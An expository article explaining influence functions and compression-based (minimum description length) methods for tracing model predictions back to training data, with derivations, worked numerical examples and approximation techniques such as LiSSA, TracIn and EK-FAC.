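# Influence functions and compression as tools for analysing training data and predictions

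## What the two tools ask of a trained model and its data

Machine-learning models get their behaviour from data. Training adjusts thousands or billions of numbers until the model fits a set of examples, but nobody writes down how the resulting model works. Influence functions and compression-based methods are two families of tools for tracing a trained model back to its data. An influence function estimates how much a single training example contributed to a particular prediction. A compression-based method measures how few bits are needed to encode a dataset, or part of it, and the short description then serves as an account of what the data contains. Both ideas are older than the models researchers now apply them to. Influence functions come from the robust statistics of the 1970s, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted them to neural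 networks. Jorma Rissanen began publishing on the minimum description length principle, which underlies much of the compression work, in 1978.

In *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions*, Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026) trained a small network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. They chose a test image of a 4 that the network had classified as a 2 and estimated the influence of the training images on that mistake. Among the ten most influential images, six were 2s that looked rather like the misclassified 4, and three were 4s. According to the estimates, the 2s had pushed the network towards the error and the 4s had pushed it away.

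That answers the question of which training examples led to this prediction. It does not show how much regularity the 60,000 images contain as a whole, how far their pixels determine their labels, or how many of them are unusual.

In practice, the two questions overlap. *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2018) examines a network that misclassified 15 of 181 test photographs of antelopes, 12 of them as deer. The paper uses representer points, a relative of influence functions that expresses the network's output as a weighted sum over training examples. For all 12 photographs, the same four training images were among the strongest evidence against "antelope". Each of the four contained antelopes but was labelled as another animal, such as zebra or elephant. The dataset gave pictures of several species only one label each, and this was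 discovered only because someone investigated those 12 errors.

Both families are post-hoc methods, applied after training ends, and they leave the model unchanged. The analyst may train other models for comparison or to encode the data, and some attribution methods need copies of the model saved during training, so the final model is not always enough. A model without its training data is of little use to either family.

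### Loss, gradient and Hessian

For a classifier, a training example is an input together with a label, here an image and the digit it shows. For a language model, it is a stretch of text. The parameters, written θ, are the numbers that training adjusts. The loss L(z, θ) measures how badly the model with parameters θ does on an example z. For classifiers, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label, so it is close to zero when the model is confident and correct, and large when it is confident and wrong. The goal of training is to find the θ that minimises the average loss over all n training examples.

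The gradient of a loss consists of one slope per parameter, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes as that parameter increases. Most of training consists of computing the gradient on a batch of examples and moving the parameters θ a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. If training has converged, individual examples generally still have nonzero gradients, but these nearly cancel, so the average gradient over the whole training set is close to zero.

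How far the parameters move when one training example is removed depends on the curvature of the training loss around them. The Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, describes this curvature. With a single parameter w, it is one number. Suppose the average loss is (a/2)(w − w₀)², a bowl with its lowest point at w₀ and curvature a. If removing an example adds a constant slope of 1 to this loss, the lowest point moves by 1/a, which is 0.1 in a steep bowl with a = 10 and 10 in a shallow one with a = 0.1. The curvature comes from the other training examples, so Koh and Liang interpret the Hessian as those examples' resistance to the removal of one point.

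### Leaving one example out

The query is the prediction or text that one wants to trace back to the training data. In the MNIST case, it is the misread image with its true label, 4. Training data attribution means scoring each training example by its contribution to such a behaviour. Most work scores individual examples, though *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lists variants that score single tokens (the word fragments a language model processes), groups of examples or whole sources of data.

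What would an exact score be? The natural comparison is with a model that never had the example. Retraining means running the same training procedure again on altered data, and the leave-one-out effect is the change in the model's behaviour when one example is gone and everything else is the same. In the form that Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, give it, the effect of example i on query q is

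L(q, θ₋ᵢ) − L(q, θ),

where θ₋ᵢ are the parameters after training without example i. A positive value means that the loss on the query went up when the example was missing, so the example had helped. The sign is a regular source of confusion, because the literature has no single convention. Jørgensen and colleagues score the effect of giving an example more weight, and with them a positive score marks an example that did harm.

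A layperson can understand the definition, and it applies to any kind of model, but scoring every example takes n + 1 training runs, one on the full data and one for each omission. For MNIST, which is small by current standards, that is 60,001 runs, or about six weeks of computing at a minute each. When Koh and Liang checked their estimates against real retraining for one misclassified digit, they tested 500 of the 55,000 training images with a simple linear classifier and 100 with a neural network.

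Randomness in training adds to the problem. Training usually starts from random parameters and goes through the data in random order, so two runs on identical data give somewhat different models, and that variation can easily hide the effect of a single example. Averaging over many runs reduces the error, but halving it takes about four times as many runs. *LoRIF* (2026) measured leave-one-out effects for just 50 training sequences on GPT2-small, a language model from 2019, using 50 random seeds, and this took 2,550 training runs. The training set had only 1,024 sequences, but covering all of them in the same way would have taken 51,250 runs.

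Even a perfectly measured influence score gives only the effect of removing one example. If the training set has two nearly identical 2s, removing either one may change very little because the other is still there, while removing both could reverse the prediction. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that the joint effect of a set of related examples is often larger than the sum of their separate effects. A low score therefore doesn't prove that the material in an example was unimportant.

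Influence functions estimate the leave-one-out effect without retraining. They use the gradient of the query's loss, the gradient of the training example's loss and the Hessian, all computed at the trained model's parameters. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) still gives the infeasibility of retraining as the reason to use them.

### Counting in bits

Compression measures the dataset as a whole in bits. The code length of an outcome is the number of bits needed to encode it, equal to −log₂ p if a model gives the outcome probability p. An outcome with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits, because eight equally likely outcomes need eight different codewords and there are 2³ = 8 strings of three binary digits. When probabilities are unequal, likelier outcomes get shorter codewords. If a, b and c have probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, their codewords can be 0, 10 and 11, which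 take 1, 2 and 2 bits. No codeword is the beginning of another, so a receiver can split any string of them without separators.

A code of this kind can have only a limited number of short codewords, because the sum of 2 to the power −length, over all outcomes, is at most 1 (the Kraft inequality), just as probabilities add up to at most 1. Once the sum reaches 1, making one outcome's codeword shorter requires making others longer. For this reason, Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, treats code lengths and probabilities as interchangeable and ignores the actual codewords. Code lengths then need not be whole numbers of bits, since rounding adds at most one bit when a long sequence is encoded as a whole.

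Code lengths add up over a dataset. Someone with no idea which digit comes next gives each of the ten labels probability 1/10 and needs 3.32 bits per label, or about 199,000 bits for the 60,000 MNIST labels. With a classifier that puts most of its probability on the right digit, encoding the labels takes far fewer bits. This code length is the loss that training minimises, the negative log probability of the labels, apart from the base of the logarithm. The leave-one-out effect can also be measured in bits. Suppose a network gives the true label of the misread 4 a probability of 1/8, and 1/4 after retraining without one of the lookalike 2s. The label's code length falls from 3 bits to 2, so the effect of that training image is −1 bit.

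### The shortest description

A total in bits depends on the model that supplied the probabilities. Kolmogorov complexity instead measures the shortest description of the data by any means, defined as the length of the shortest computer program that prints the data and then halts. Changing the programming language changes this length by at most a constant that does not grow with the data, so the choice is negligible for a long dataset but may matter for a short one.

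No program can compute this number for every string. Running every program up to about the length of the data and keeping the shortest that prints it does not work, because some programs never halt and, as *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (2020) explains, it is undecidable which ones. No other method works either. Suppose a program of a million bits could compute the complexity of any string. With a few more lines, it could go through all strings in order and print the first one with a complexity above a billion bits. The extended program would be little more than a million bits long, but by definition no program that short can print that string.

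Any working compressor gives an upper bound on the length of the shortest description of the data, since it shows that a description of a certain length exists. Bounds from different compressors can lie far apart. Hurwitz, Raff and Nicholas (2026) report in *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* that the everyday program gzip reduces one gigabyte of Wikipedia to about 323 megabytes, while the best entry in a long-running contest, as of September 2026, reduces it to about 97. Both figures include the size of the program itself. The второй result is smaller because that compressor has a better model of the same text.

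Practical methods therefore give up on arbitrary programs and choose among a restricted set of models. The minimum description length principle, MDL for short, prefers the model H that minimises

L(H) + L(D | H),

the bits for the model plus the bits for the data D given the model. This is the two-part code. The first term keeps the second honest. A curve with enough coefficients can pass through every point in a table of measurements, which leaves no errors to encode, but by then there are as many coefficients to write down as there were points.

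Grünwald gives an example of this sum. A sequence of 10,000 binary digits has four times as many 0s as 1s and no other pattern. Written out literally, it takes 10,000 bits. A two-part code first encodes the number of 1s, which takes 14 bits because the number lies between 0 and 10,000. It then encodes the digits themselves. Since 2,000 of them are 1s, each 1 has probability 1/5 and takes 2.32 bits, and each 0 has probability 4/5 and takes 0.32 bits. The digits take about 7,219 bits in total, and the whole message takes about 7,233.

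A short message counts as an account of the data partly because chance almost never produces one. Any code fixed in advance has too few short codewords for most sequences, so it can shorten fewer than one in a million random sequences by more than 20 bits. A saving of over 2,700 bits therefore means that the sequence belongs to a tiny subset of all sequences, which the model part of the message specifies as those in which one digit in five is a 1. The code must be fixed in advance because anyone who has seen the data can design a code that gives that very sequence the codeword 1. Counting the model's length as part of the message closes this loophole.

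The two parts also separate structure from noise. In MDL terms, the model part is structure, the regularity in the data, and the remainder is noise, in this case the information about exactly where the 1s fall. This requires no assumption about how the data arose, such as whether a biased coin really produced the sequence. "Noise" means only what the models under consideration did not compress. The digits of π would be classed as pure noise under any model that only counts digits, even though a short program can print them.

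The two-part code is hard to apply to neural networks in practice. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes the supervised case as a message between two people who both have the inputs, such as images. Alice sends Bob a set of parameters, then the labels encoded with the resulting model. The number of bits the parameters take depends on how finely she rounds them, and no precision is obviously right. Naively using 32 bits for each of the 11 million parameters in ResNet18, a common image network, would take 352 million bits, while the MNIST labels take only about 199,000 bits to send without a model. Prequential coding avoids sending parameters by encoding the data in sequence with a model retrained on what has already been sent.

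### What goes in and what comes out

An influence function takes the trained parameters, the training examples and a query, and returns one signed score per training example for that query. For a different misread digit, the analyst has to compute all 60,000 scores again. To say anything about the dataset in general, the analyst has to combine the scores from many queries, for example by averaging them.

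A compression-based method takes data and a code, or a class of models that can act as one, and returns a number of bits. That number can be for the whole dataset, for a feature (how many fewer bits the labels take to send once the receiver also knows that feature), or for one example (how many bits a particular trained model saves on it). The model half of a two-part code can also be informative in itself, which is part of the appeal of MDL in data mining. *Modern MDL meets Data Mining* (Vreeken and Yamanishi, 2019) lists pattern mining, clustering and anomaly detection among its uses. Compression-based methods don't require a query, and the cruder ones can use gzip instead of a trained model. But the number of bits in a dataset doesn't help identify the training examples behind a particular prediction, such as the six 2s behind a misread 4.

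## Deriving an influence function

Influence functions began as a way to check how easily bad data could distort a statistical estimate. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, treated an estimator such as the mean as a function of the data's distribution and studied what is essentially its first derivative. This derivative is the rate at which the estimate changes as a tiny share of the data shifts to some value x. For the mean, the rate is x minus the mean, which grows without limit as x gets more extreme, so a single extreme value can move the mean arbitrarily far. For the median, the rate stays bounded, which is why statisticians call the median robust.

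*Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression* (Cook, 1977) measures how far the fitted coefficients move when the analyst deletes one observation from the dataset. An exact formula gives the effect of every such deletion from a single fit, so the analyst doesn't have to run a new regression for each observation. The formula uses each observation's residual, which is its distance from the fit, and a number between 0 and 1, now usually called leverage, which is larger for observations with unusual inputs. An observation with a residual of 1 (in units of its standard error) and a leverage of 0.9 has the same overall impact on the fit as one with a residual of 5.2 and a leverage of 0.25.

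The most influential observation is not always the one that fits worst. One of Cook's examples is a regression of employment on six economic variables for the years 1947 to 1962. The year 1956 had the largest residual relative to its standard error, but deleting 1951, the first full year of the Korean War, would have moved the coefficients furthest.

Hampel's curve describes an underlying distribution, and Cook (1986) thought it might be "more of a hindrance than a help" for diagnosing a particular dataset. Koh and Liang's starting formula, in which an observation's weight changes slightly, came from a 1982 book by Cook and Weisberg. Before 2017, statisticians had mostly used such formulas on small problems, one of which had 24 observations and 10 parameters.

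### From a small weight to a change in loss

An example is either in the training set or not, and calculus needs something that varies smoothly. The derivation therefore gives example zᵢ an adjustable extra weight ε. Let R(θ) be the average training loss and θ* the trained parameters, where R is lowest. With the extra weight, training minimises

R(θ) + ε L(zᵢ, θ),

and the lowest point of this new loss, θ(ε), depends on ε. At ε = 0 it is θ*. Each example already has weight 1/n in the average, so ε = −1/n cancels example i and gives θ₋ᵢ, the parameters after training without it. (The remaining sum is still divided by n instead of n − 1, but rescaling a loss does not move its lowest point.)

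At a minimum the slope is zero in every direction:

∇R(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(zᵢ, θ(ε)) = 0,

where ∇ stands for the gradient. The equation holds for every small ε, so its left side stays at zero as ε changes, and the derivative of the left side with respect to ε is zero too. The weight ε appears both as a factor in front of the second term and inside θ(ε). Differentiating both gives

[∇²R + ε ∇²L(zᵢ)] dθ/dε + ∇L(zᵢ) = 0.

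The bracket contains the curvature of the whole training loss and, multiplied by ε, the curvature of the single example's loss. At ε = 0 the example's own curvature drops out, leaving the Hessian H of the training loss at θ*. Solving for the rate of change gives

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(zᵢ, θ*).

This is the influence of the example on the parameters. Removing the example means changing ε by −1/n, and if the rate stays about the same over that distance, the parameters shift by

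θ₋ᵢ − θ* ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(zᵢ, θ*).

To get from the parameters to the query q, the chain rule multiplies this shift by the slope of the query's loss:

L(q, θ₋ᵢ) − L(q, θ*) ≈ (1/n) ∇L(q, θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(zᵢ, θ*).

The raised T means multiplying the vectors on either side entry by entry and summing the products, which gives a single number. The left side is the leave-one-out effect, and everything on the right comes from one trained model. Deng and colleagues write the result for any differentiable function of the parameters, such as the gap between the scores of two possible answers. Replacing the query's loss with another such function changes only the first gradient. For large networks, H is the hardest term to compute. A model with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, so researchers have to approximate it.

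### What each factor contributes

The gradient ∇L(zᵢ) is the example's pull on the parameters at the end of training. In logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the pixels into a probability, the gradient is the image scaled by the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. The scale factor is 0.01 for an image whose correct label gets 99%, and 0.9 for one whose correct label gets 10%. If the two images are equally bright, the second has a gradient about ninety times as large. Well-fitted examples therefore tend to get low scores, even when the model learned a lot from them early in training.

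The inverse Hessian turns the pull into a movement, which is larger in directions where the loss curves less. It also links parameters to each other, which can reverse the sign of a score. Suppose two neighbouring pixels nearly always have ink together, so most training images constrain only the sum of their weights. A training image of a 7 with ink in only the second pixel pushes that pixel's weight up, and the first pixel's weight falls to compensate. The model then gives a lower probability of 7 to a test image of a 7 with ink in only the first pixel, even though both images have the same label.

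Koh and Liang found this effect in real images when they trained a logistic regression to tell 1s from 7s. With the full formula, many training 7s turned out to be harmful to a test 7. When they left out the inverse Hessian, every training 7 counted as helpful and every 1 as harmful, because pixel values are never negative and the sign of the influence then depends only on whether the labels match. When they left out the scaling by the wrong label's probability, they overestimated the influence of many training images that the model already fitted well. A search for similar-looking images includes neither correction.

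The query's gradient ∇L(q) isolates the part of the parameter shift that affects this prediction. A training example can shift the parameters considerably and still score zero if the shift is in a direction that doesn't change the query's loss. When the query is the training example itself, the formula gives self-influence, which helps find mislabelled data.

### Signs and units

The formula above keeps the sign of the leave-one-out effect, so a helpful example gets a positive score. Koh and Liang stop one step earlier and report the derivative with respect to added weight. This derivative has a minus sign in front, so a helpful example gets a negative score. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) drops both the minus sign and the factor 1/n, which makes the scores of helpful examples positive again.

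The label chosen for the query can also reverse the meaning of a score. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) uses the loss on the label that the model predicted, and a positive score in that paper marks an example that supports the prediction, whether or not the prediction is correct. For the handwritten 4 that a network misread as a 2, the lookalike 2s in the training set are harmful if the query carries its true label, 4, but supportive if it carries the predicted label, 2. Both interpretations are valid, but a reader needs to know which label was used to understand a table of scores.

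The size of a score also depends on how it is defined. With the factor 1/n, a score is an estimated change in loss. Without it, the score is n times larger. Some papers rescale further. The 2020 paper converts its scores to standard deviations from the average over the training set, while Sindlinger and colleagues divide by the lengths of the curvature-corrected gradients so that a few very large gradients do not dominate. Scores rescaled like this can rank training examples, but they no longer estimate how much the loss would change.

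### A worked example with four numbers

The whole calculation can be done by hand when the model has one parameter. Let the training data be 1, 2, 3 and 10, and let the model be a number θ with loss ½(x − θ)² on an example x. The average loss is lowest at the mean, so the fitted value is θ* = 4. The gradient of an example's loss is θ − x, which at θ* is 3, 2, 1 and −6 for the four examples. Each example's loss has curvature 1, so the average curvature, H, is also 1.

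If we remove the 10, the formula gives a shift of (1/4) × 1 × (−6) = −1.5, which moves the fit from 4 to 2.5. The true new fit is 2, the mean of 1, 2 and 3.

For a query at 1, the loss at the fit is ½ × 3² = 4.5 and its gradient is 3, so the formula estimates a change of 3 × (−1.5) = −4.5, which would bring the loss to zero. Retraining actually brings it to ½ × 1² = 0.5, a change of −4. For a query at 3, the gradient is 1 and the estimate is −1.5, which is impossible because the loss starts at 0.5 and cannot fall below zero. The true change is 0, because the fit moves from 1 above the query to 1 below it.

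The same steps for every training example give this table:

| Example removed | New fit, estimated | New fit, true | Loss change for query at 1, estimated | True | Loss change for query at 3, estimated | True |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.75 | 5 | 2.25 | 3.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4.67 | 1.5 | 2.22 | 0.5 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 4.25 | 4.33 | 0.75 | 1.06 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 2 | −4.5 | −4 | −1.5 | 0 |

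The estimates contain two separate errors, and the first is in the fit. Every estimated shift is exactly three quarters of the true one, because the formula uses the curvature of all four examples, while removing an example also removes its curvature. With three examples left, the curvature of the sum is 3/4 instead of 1, and dividing −1.5 by 3/4 gives the correct shift of −2. The removed example's curvature is the term that dropped out of the derivation at ε = 0.

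The second error comes from treating the query's loss as a straight line. For the query at 1, the slope is 3 when the fit is at 4, but only 1 when the fit reaches 2. Extending the initial slope over the true shift would give −6, which overstates the fall in loss by 2. The estimated shift is too short, which understates the fall by 1.5, so the two errors nearly cancel and the result, −4.5, is off by only 0.5. For the query at 3, extending the initial slope over the true shift would give −2. The slope changes sign when the fit passes 3, which a straight line cannot represent. The shorter estimated shift reduces the error from 2 to 1.5, which is still three times the query's initial loss.

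In both pairs of columns, the estimates still rank the four examples correctly from most to least helpful, although for the query at 3 they make the 10 look harmful when removing it makes no difference. The estimates in each column also add up to zero, as they do at any true minimum, because the training gradients cancel there. So by this measure, a query with any helpful examples must also have harmful ones.

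Both errors shrink quickly with more data. If each of the four numbers appears 250 times, removing one of the 10s moves the fit by about 0.006. The estimated change for the query at 3 is then −0.00600, and the true change is −0.00599. But the estimates for all 250 copies of the 10 again add up to −1.5, while the true effect of removing them together is still 0. Koh and Liang left open the question of how removing whole groups affects predictions.

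Cook's exact formula accounts for the missing quarter. For linear regression, the influence formula gives the exact shift from deleting an example, multiplied by 1 − v, where v is that example's leverage. When the model is just a mean, every example has v = 1/n, which is 1/4 here. In larger regressions v can be much higher. Cook's figures for the employment data imply a leverage of about 0.62 for 1951, so the influence formula would recover only about 38% of that year's effect on the coefficients. The leverages in a regression add up to the number of fitted coefficients, so the shortfall is worst when a model has many parameters for the amount of data.

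### Changing an example instead of removing it

A similar derivation covers edits, such as correcting a label. We add weight ε to the new version of the example and subtract the same weight from the old one, so the new gradient minus the old gradient replaces the example's gradient in the formula. In the worked example, suppose that the 10 was a typing error for 6. The gradient at the fit changes from −6 to −2, a difference of 4, and the formula moves the fit by −4/4 = −1, from 4 to 3. This time the result is exactly the new mean, because the new value adds the same curvature as the old one.

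Koh and Liang used this version to work out which changes to a training image would do most damage to a chosen prediction. Their classifier, which separated dogs from fish, was a large pre-trained network. They retrained only its last layer, on 1,800 images, and it classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. For each of the 591, they altered one training image too slightly for anyone to see and retrained the last layer, repeating both steps up to 100 times. This flipped 335 of the predictions (57%). Altering ten training images per test image flipped all but one. The formula evidently gave a useful direction for changing the images. The attack is weaker evidence that the formula gets the size of an effect right, because it recomputed the influence after every retraining and could correct earlier errors.

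### What the derivation assumes

The first assumption is that training has reached a true minimum. If training stops early, the average gradient is some vector g instead of zero, and further training would move the parameters even if the data stayed the same. Koh and Liang show that the formula keeps some meaning close to a minimum. They consider one Newton step, a jump to the minimum of the quadratic function that matches the loss's slope and curvature at the current point. To a first approximation, the step after reweighting an example is the usual influence term plus −H⁻¹g. Since −H⁻¹g is the same for every example, comparisons between examples still make sense.

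The second assumption is that the loss is twice differentiable and its Hessian H is positive definite, which means that the loss curves upwards in every direction around θ*. If the curvature is zero in some direction, H has no inverse, because inverting it would mean dividing by zero. If the loss curves downwards in some direction, θ* is not a minimum, and dividing by the negative curvature reverses the estimated movement in that direction.

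The usual fix is damping, which adds a small constant λ to the curvature in every direction. In a direction with curvature 0.001, a pull of size 1 would move the parameters by 1,000 without damping and by about 91 with λ = 0.01. In a direction with curvature 10, the same λ makes almost no difference. Damping has the same effect as penalising large parameter changes, so the estimate now describes a model whose parameters are held near their current values. The choice of λ is a matter of judgement.

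The third assumption is that the parameters change little, and so does the query's loss along the way. Removing one example from a large dataset usually satisfies this better than removing one from a dataset of four. Sindlinger and colleagues note that ordinary neural networks usually violate the first two assumptions. For these networks, the derivation is a reason to try the formula but does not guarantee the result.

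### The 2017 comparison with retraining

Koh and Liang compared their estimates with real leave-one-out effects on three kinds of model. For each one, they chose a test example the model got wrong and removed the training examples with the largest estimated influence on it.

The easiest case, which satisfies the assumptions, was logistic regression on all ten MNIST digits, with 55,000 training images and 7,840 parameters. For the 500 most influential images, the estimated and actual changes matched closely. They still matched when the product of the inverse Hessian and the query's gradient was estimated from 50,000 random draws from the training data, fewer than the number of training images.

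For the second model, a linear support vector machine that separated 1s from 7s, the loss has a kink. It is zero for examples well on the correct side of the boundary and rises in a straight line for the rest, so its second derivative carries no information about how close an example is to the kink. The plain formula overestimated the changes considerably. Koh and Liang then kept the trained weights but computed the influence with a slightly rounded version of the loss. For the 100 most influential images, the correlation between estimated and actual changes was 0.95, and with a much rounder version it was still 0.91. (A correlation of 1 means that the points lie exactly on a rising straight line.)

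The third model was a small convolutional network, a type of neural network designed for images, with 2,616 parameters. It was trained on a tenth of the MNIST training images because repeated retraining took a lot of computation. After 500,000 training steps it had not converged and its Hessian was not positive definite, so the influence calculation used damping with λ = 0.01. For the 100 most influential images, the correlation was 0.86.

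That result was encouraging for a model that broke two of the assumptions, and it did much to make influence functions popular in machine learning. But the test was narrow. The network was tiny even by 2017 standards, and retraining started from the already trained parameters and ran for 30,000 steps, which leaves out most of the randomness of training from scratch. A correlation also doesn't show that the estimates are the right size. In the four-number example, the estimated shifts of the fit correlate perfectly with the true ones, but each is a quarter too small.

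## Computing influence in large neural networks

The neural network that Koh and Liang checked against retraining had 2,616 parameters, so its Hessian had fewer than seven million entries. With a billion parameters, a modest size for a language model, the Hessian has 10¹⁸ entries. At four bytes each, they would fill four million one-terabyte disks. Building and inverting the matrix takes on the order of np² + p³ operations for n training examples and p parameters. The second term alone is 10²⁷ operations, which would take about 30,000 years on a processor that performs 10¹⁵ per second.

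The Hessian of a neural network usually has no inverse, so computing influence takes more than a faster machine. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones on unchanged. Doubling every weight into such a unit and halving every weight out of it changes no prediction, so at a minimum of the loss, the curvature in that direction is zero. Large networks have many flat directions of this and other kinds, and if training stopped early, the loss may curve downwards in some directions.

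The training gradients require separate computation. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) point out in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* that calculating a gradient for every text in a language model's training corpus takes about as much compute as training the model. The plain procedure repeats this calculation for each query.

### Damping and the Gauss-Newton matrix

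Damping with a constant λ makes the curvature matrix invertible even when some directions are flat. An influence score is a sum of contributions from separate directions, and *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) shows that damping multiplies the contribution from a direction with curvature μ by μ/(μ + λ). This factor is close to 1 when μ is much larger than λ and falls gradually towards 0 as μ shrinks, so the flattest directions contribute almost nothing to the score.

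Negative curvature is harder to deal with. With λ = 0.01, a curvature of −0.02 becomes −0.01, and the contribution from that direction still has the wrong sign. Most methods for large networks therefore replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, which has no negative curvature. The idea is easiest to see with one parameter. If the network's output is f(θ), the target is y and the loss is ½(f − y)², the second derivative of the loss is

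(f′)² + (f − y) f″.

The first term is never negative. The second comes from the curvature of the network's output as a function of θ, and the Gauss-Newton approximation drops it. This makes little difference on examples that the model fits well, because f − y is then close to zero. With many parameters and outputs, the Gauss-Newton matrix is the average of JᵀH_yJ over the data, where J contains the derivative of each output with respect to each parameter and H_y contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. Adding any positive damping then makes this matrix invertible.

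For language models and most classifiers, the Gauss-Newton matrix equals the Fisher information matrix, which is easier to estimate. To estimate it, one draws a label at random from the model's predicted probabilities, computes the gradient for that label (a "pseudo-gradient", since the label does not come from the training data) and averages the products of all pairs of gradient entries. Using the real labels is more convenient because their gradients are needed anyway, but Sindlinger and colleagues caution that the resulting matrix approximates the curvature only loosely.

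These substitutions also change what the formula estimates. According to *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022), the damped Gauss-Newton version approximates how the model would respond to an example while staying close to its current weights and outputs, rather than the effect of retraining.

### Solving for one query at a time

Influence scores for a query q can be computed from a single vector, v = H⁻¹∇L(q), without computing the full inverse Hessian. Each training example's score is the dot product of v with that example's gradient. Koh and Liang found v by repeatedly multiplying the Hessian by a vector. Each multiplication takes about as much computation as a gradient and doesn't require forming the Hessian.

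The LiSSA algorithm works roughly like this for one parameter with curvature c between 0 and 1. To divide 1 by c, start with r = 1 and repeatedly replace r with 1 + (1 − c)r. For c = 0.5, r goes from 1 to 1.5 to 1.75 and approaches 2, the right answer. For c = 0.001, the right answer is 1,000, but r is only 633 after 1,000 repetitions. Networks have many directions with little curvature, so LiSSA can need thousands of steps, and it has to repeat them all for each new query. Before 2023, the largest models anyone had applied influence functions to were image networks with 300 million parameters.

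### Leaving out the curvature

The cheapest solution is to do without the Hessian. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, start from a single training step. A step of size η on training example z moves the parameters by −η∇L(z), so the query's loss changes by about

−η ∇L(q) · ∇L(z).

A positive dot product means the step reduced the loss on the query. The TracIn method adds up η times this dot product over all the steps that used z.

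The one-number model with loss ½(x − θ)² shows how TracIn differs from an influence function. Suppose training starts at θ = 0 and takes a step of size 0.1 on the example 10. The example's gradient is −10, so θ moves to 1. The gradient for a query at 3 is −3, so TracIn estimates that the step lowers the query's loss by 0.1 × 30 = 3. The true fall is 2.5. If the 10 comes up again when θ has reached 4, the gradients are −6 and 1, so the step raises the query's loss. An influence function computed at θ = 4 shows only this harmful effect, while TracIn also includes the earlier fall in loss.

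Recomputing every step would mean repeating the training run, so the practical version, TracInCP, uses a few saved checkpoints (copies of the model from different points in training). It assumes that training used each example once between checkpoints. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that this can make the estimates less accurate. But Hammoudeh and Lowd count it as an advantage that TracInCP gives two identical examples the same score. Step-by-step TracIn almost always gives them different scores, because training reached them at different moments.

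Many researchers use only the last checkpoint. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) lists two forms: GradDot, the dot product of the two gradients, and GradCos, the cosine of the angle between them. GradDot is the influence formula with H replaced by the identity matrix, as if the loss curved equally in every direction. It therefore omits the inverse Hessian's corrections for flat directions and linked parameters.

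TracIn's derivation also assumes plain gradient descent, but most language models are trained with Adam or a similar optimiser, which rescales the step for each parameter according to the size of its recent gradients. *LESS* (2024), a method for choosing fine-tuning data, accounts for this by comparing the query's gradient with the update that Adam would make for each training example.

### K-FAC and EK-FAC

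Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC), introduced in 2015, keeps the curvature but assumes that it has a simple structure. A linear layer multiplies an input vector a by a weight matrix to get an output vector s. For a single token, the gradient for the weight connecting input j to output i is the input aⱼ times the loss's gradient with respect to the output sᵢ. The curvature for a pair of weights is then the average, over the data, of the product of two inputs and two output gradients. K-FAC replaces this average with the average product of the two inputs times the average product of the two output gradients, which would be exact if inputs and output gradients were statistically independent.

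K-FAC approximates a layer's curvature as A ⊗ S, where A is an M × M matrix for the inputs, S is a P × P matrix for the output gradients, and the Kronecker product ⊗ multiplies every entry of A by every entry of S. The inverse of A ⊗ S is A⁻¹ ⊗ S⁻¹, so two small inversions replace one much larger one. K-FAC also treats the curvature between different layers as zero.

EK-FAC adds a correction based on eigenvectors, which for matrices like A and S are perpendicular axes along which the quantities vary without being correlated. For one linear layer, the steps are:

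1. Run training texts through the model. At each position, draw a next token from the model's predictions and compute the pseudo-gradient for the layer's outputs.
2. Average the products of all pairs of inputs to get A, and of all pairs of output pseudo-gradients to get S.
3. Compute the eigenvectors of A and S and store them as the columns of two matrices, Q_A and Q_S.
4. Go through the data a second time. Rotate each text's pseudo-gradient D (a P × M matrix) onto the new axes by computing Q_Sᵀ D Q_A, then average the square of each entry. The resulting P × M table, Λ, contains one curvature per rotated weight.
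5. Rotate the query's gradient V in the same way, divide each entry by the matching entry of Λ plus λ, and rotate the result X back by computing Q_S X Q_Aᵀ.
6. Take the dot product of this matrix with a training text's gradient for the layer. The sum over all layers is the text's score.

Plain K-FAC skips step 4 and gets the curvatures by multiplying the eigenvalues of A and S, which are the amounts of variation along their axes.

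A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights. Its full Hessian has 10¹² entries, which take up 4 terabytes at four bytes each. EK-FAC stores Q_A, Q_S and Λ, which have a million entries each and take up 12 megabytes in total. This is about 333,000 times less than the full Hessian and three times as much as the layer itself. The storage relative to the layer is higher when the numbers of inputs and outputs differ. With 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, EK-FAC needs 5.25 times the storage of the layer.

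More data does not remove the errors from assuming independence or from ignoring curvature between layers. Language models add a difficulty because a text's gradient is a sum over its tokens, which are related to each other. Grosse and colleagues fit A and S as if the tokens were independent, then use the whole text's pseudo-gradient in step 4, so at least the individual curvatures in Λ account for those relations. ASTRA, the method in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025), returns to iterative solving but uses EK-FAC to guide the steps, so it needs fewer of them.

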